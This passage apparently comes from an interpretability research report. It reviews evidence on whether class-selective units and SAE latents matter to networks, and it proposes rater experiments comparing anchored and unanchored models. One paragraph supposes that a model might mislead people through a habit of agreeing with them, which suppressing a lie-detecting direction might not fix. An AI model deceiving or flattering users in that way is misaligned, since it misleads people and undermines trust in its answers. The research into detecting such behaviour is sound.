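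Latents were also easier to interpret in models that reflected the broad categories people use. This finding is the closest to the idea that organised features are easier to understand, and it fits the high scores of the two models trained with class labels. But it is a correlation across only six models, which differ in much more than how they organise concepts. With so few models, a correlation must be above about 0.81 to be significant by the usual standard. Colin and colleagues also excluded latents that fire on more than 10% of image patches, which could have removed the most general parent features.

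### Are the most selective units the most useful?

If concentrating a concept in one unit helped a network as well as its users, selective units should be especially important to it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and uses a score for class selectivity:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

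In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured each unit's importance by how much the error rose. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers.

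They also found that networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks that had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on individual units therefore seems to accompany poor generalisation, though this doesn't establish which causes which.

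Removing units from a finished network can't show whether it needed selective units to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding $-\alpha$ times the average selectivity to the loss. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units during training, and a negative one penalises them. They trained 20 networks at each setting. For ResNet18, a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, the results included:

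| Setting | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No added term ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Moderate penalty ($\alpha = -1$) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = -3$) | 0.12 | about the same as with no added term |
| Strong reward ($\alpha = 5$) | higher | about 25% |

Even the smallest reward for selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos tried reduced accuracy. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% accuracy when they reduced its selectivity to a twentieth of the normal level. Selectivity could have shifted from individual units to combinations of units, but they found that even the most selective combinations became less selective. They caution that these results concern only image classifiers.

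As Leavitt and Morcos recount, Amjad and colleagues confirmed that removing single selective units does little damage, but selectivity seemed to be beneficial when they removed groups of units. One explanation is that several units serve the same function, so removing just one has little effect. Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units lowers accuracy on particular classes and raises it on others, so the average can hide the effect. The class whose accuracy falls isn't always the one the unit responds to most strongly, which makes the unit's label a poor guide to what an intervention will do.

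Networks may develop selective units that they don't seem to need because those units are useful early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the full ImageNet collection. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, then fell. Penalising selectivity from the start made the networks perform significantly worse, but penalising it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in these layers of the finished network are left over from the stage when they were useful. In the last layers, however, selective units remained important throughout training.

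Their result conflicts with the gain that Leavitt and Morcos found from penalising selectivity throughout training. The two studies used different networks and images and penalised different layers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Both studies found that a trained classifier can do without much of its selectivity, at least before the last layers.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found some similar evidence in language models. It examined ten SAE latents that each respond to a person's name. By the paper's selectivity ratio, the latent for "Sid" was active 321 times as strongly on its own name as on others, but removing it had an effect of only 0.34. The latent for "Carol" had a ratio of 13.9 and an effect of 0.60. Across all ten, selectivity and effect correlated at −0.56. With ten latents, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time,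 so the safest conclusion is that high selectivity didn't predict a large effect.

These results are weaker evidence against anchors than they may seem, partly because class selectivity penalises general features. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a unit that responds with 1 to every animal and 0 to everything else has $\mu_{\max} = 1$ and $\mu_{\text{rest}} = 5/9$. It scores only 0.29, although it detects animals perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested selectivity for classes and not for features in general. Rewarding selectivity also affects all units at once, while an anchor reserves one direction and doesn't constrain the rest. This difference may explain why anchoring red in a transformer reduced accuracy so little. None of these experiments involved people interpreting anything. They show that a unit can be easy to label without being important, which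 is a reason to test an anchored direction's effects as well as its activations.

### Do networks keep human concepts in single units?

Some philosophers doubt that networks have units for human concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use, but don't represent these concepts in individual units. Units that supposedly stand for a concept often respond to it only weakly and don't play its role in the network's predictions.

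One reply is that the relevant part can be larger than a unit, which Freiesleben's definition allows. The group of latents for China satisfies both conditions, and single latents can too. Bricken and colleagues found that removing latents for particular kinds of text made the corresponding tokens less likely, and that fixing a latent at a high value made the model write text that matched the latent's explanation.

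Anchoring guarantees at most the first condition, because the loss trains the direction to respond to the concept. Testing the second condition requires an intervention, and so far red has passed that test only in the colour autoencoder.

Freiesleben also discusses Boge's proposal that networks develop proxies, which stand in for a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Anchors could well be proxies. For example, an anchor for "red" would be a proxy if it did not cover the hexadecimal codes, and a person who had seen only colour names would wrongly think they understood it.

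A further objection concerns the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, and that a person can understand each direction by itself. The weak version, which has much better support, claims only that networks represent some properties as directions. A network might also contain variables like the counter a computer program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. Such a counter is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so no collection of examples would reveal its meaning.

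A network might also behave as if it knew a rule without representing the rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program could always move its knights legally because many small mechanisms work together to produce legal moves, even if no direction stands for "knights move in an L". Some knowledge has to work this way, because a stored rule is useless without a mechanism that applies it, and if every such mechanism needed its own stored rule, the chain would never end.

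Rating latents one at a time can even favour the wrong description of a network. Suppose a network uses three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large dictionary might contain nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". People would find all nine easy to interpret, but the list would not show that the network combines six simpler features.

The usual reply is that anchoring can be useful without the strong hypothesis, because it gives a direction to a few chosen concepts rather than assuming that every concept already has one. This answers the objection for a concept such as red, which the network has to represent to do its task. It is less convincing for deception, because a model might mislead people through a general habit of agreeing with them, with no internal step that represents the answer as a lie. Training could still create a direction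 that responds to lies, and people could learn to predict when it is active, but suppressing it might not change the habit.

### Comparing anchored and unanchored models

To test whether anchors make features easier to interpret, one could train pairs of networks that have the same architecture, data and random seed and differ only in the anchor. The experiment could use a small language model and about 20 concepts with close relatives, such as "cat", which is related to "dog" and "horse". A third network should have an anchor with randomly shuffled labels, to show the effect of the extra loss terms alone.

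Experimenters should ask raters to compare the anchored "cat" direction with one found by a linear probe on the unanchored network, trained with the same labels that the anchor received. This separates the benefit of the anchor from the benefit of having labels. Raters would easily find the anchored direction more interpretable than a random neuron, but the labels alone could explain that difference.

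Raters would see examples from the direction's whole range of activation, but would not be told its label or the type of network. They would then mark the words in new passages where they expected the direction to be active. The passages should include near misses, such as "tiger" and "catalogue" for a "cat" direction. To test whether raters can predict the model's output, experimenters would describe an intervention and ask which answers would change. To test how long an explanation needs to be, one person could describe the direction in at most 5, 10 or 20 words, and a second person would make the predictions from that description alone.

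Collecting enough judgements is feasible. If raters are right 70% of the time for unanchored directions and 75% for anchored ones, an experiment needs about 1,250 independent judgements for each kind of direction to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Colin and colleagues planned 1,677 clicking trials per model. Judgements about the same direction aren't independent, though, so testing many directions is better than questioning many people about a few. Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their pilot study.

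Interventions may need more networks. In the colour experiments, selectivity after weight ablation had a standard deviation of 0.15 between random seeds. If the variation were the same here, ten networks of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.07 for the difference between the two kinds, and the experiment would be likely to detect a difference only if it were about 0.19 or more. Forty networks of each kind would halve both figures. The experimenters should suppress the same number of directions in every network, test unrelated abilities as well as related ones, and report how much worse the anchored networks predict ordinary text. They should decide in advance how much worse is acceptable, because a network can easily become more interpretable by learning less.

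Testing related concepts would show whether the anchor organises the features around it. If only "cat" has labels, the experimenters can train an SAE on each network, match the latents for "dog" and "horse" by their activations, and have raters test those too. If the anchor makes "cat" easier to interpret but not "dog" or "horse", it has clarified one concept without organising its neighbours. If raters do just as well with the probe's direction for "cat", the anchor has only saved the work of finding a direction, unless suppressing the anchored direction does less damage to other abilities than suppressing the probe's.
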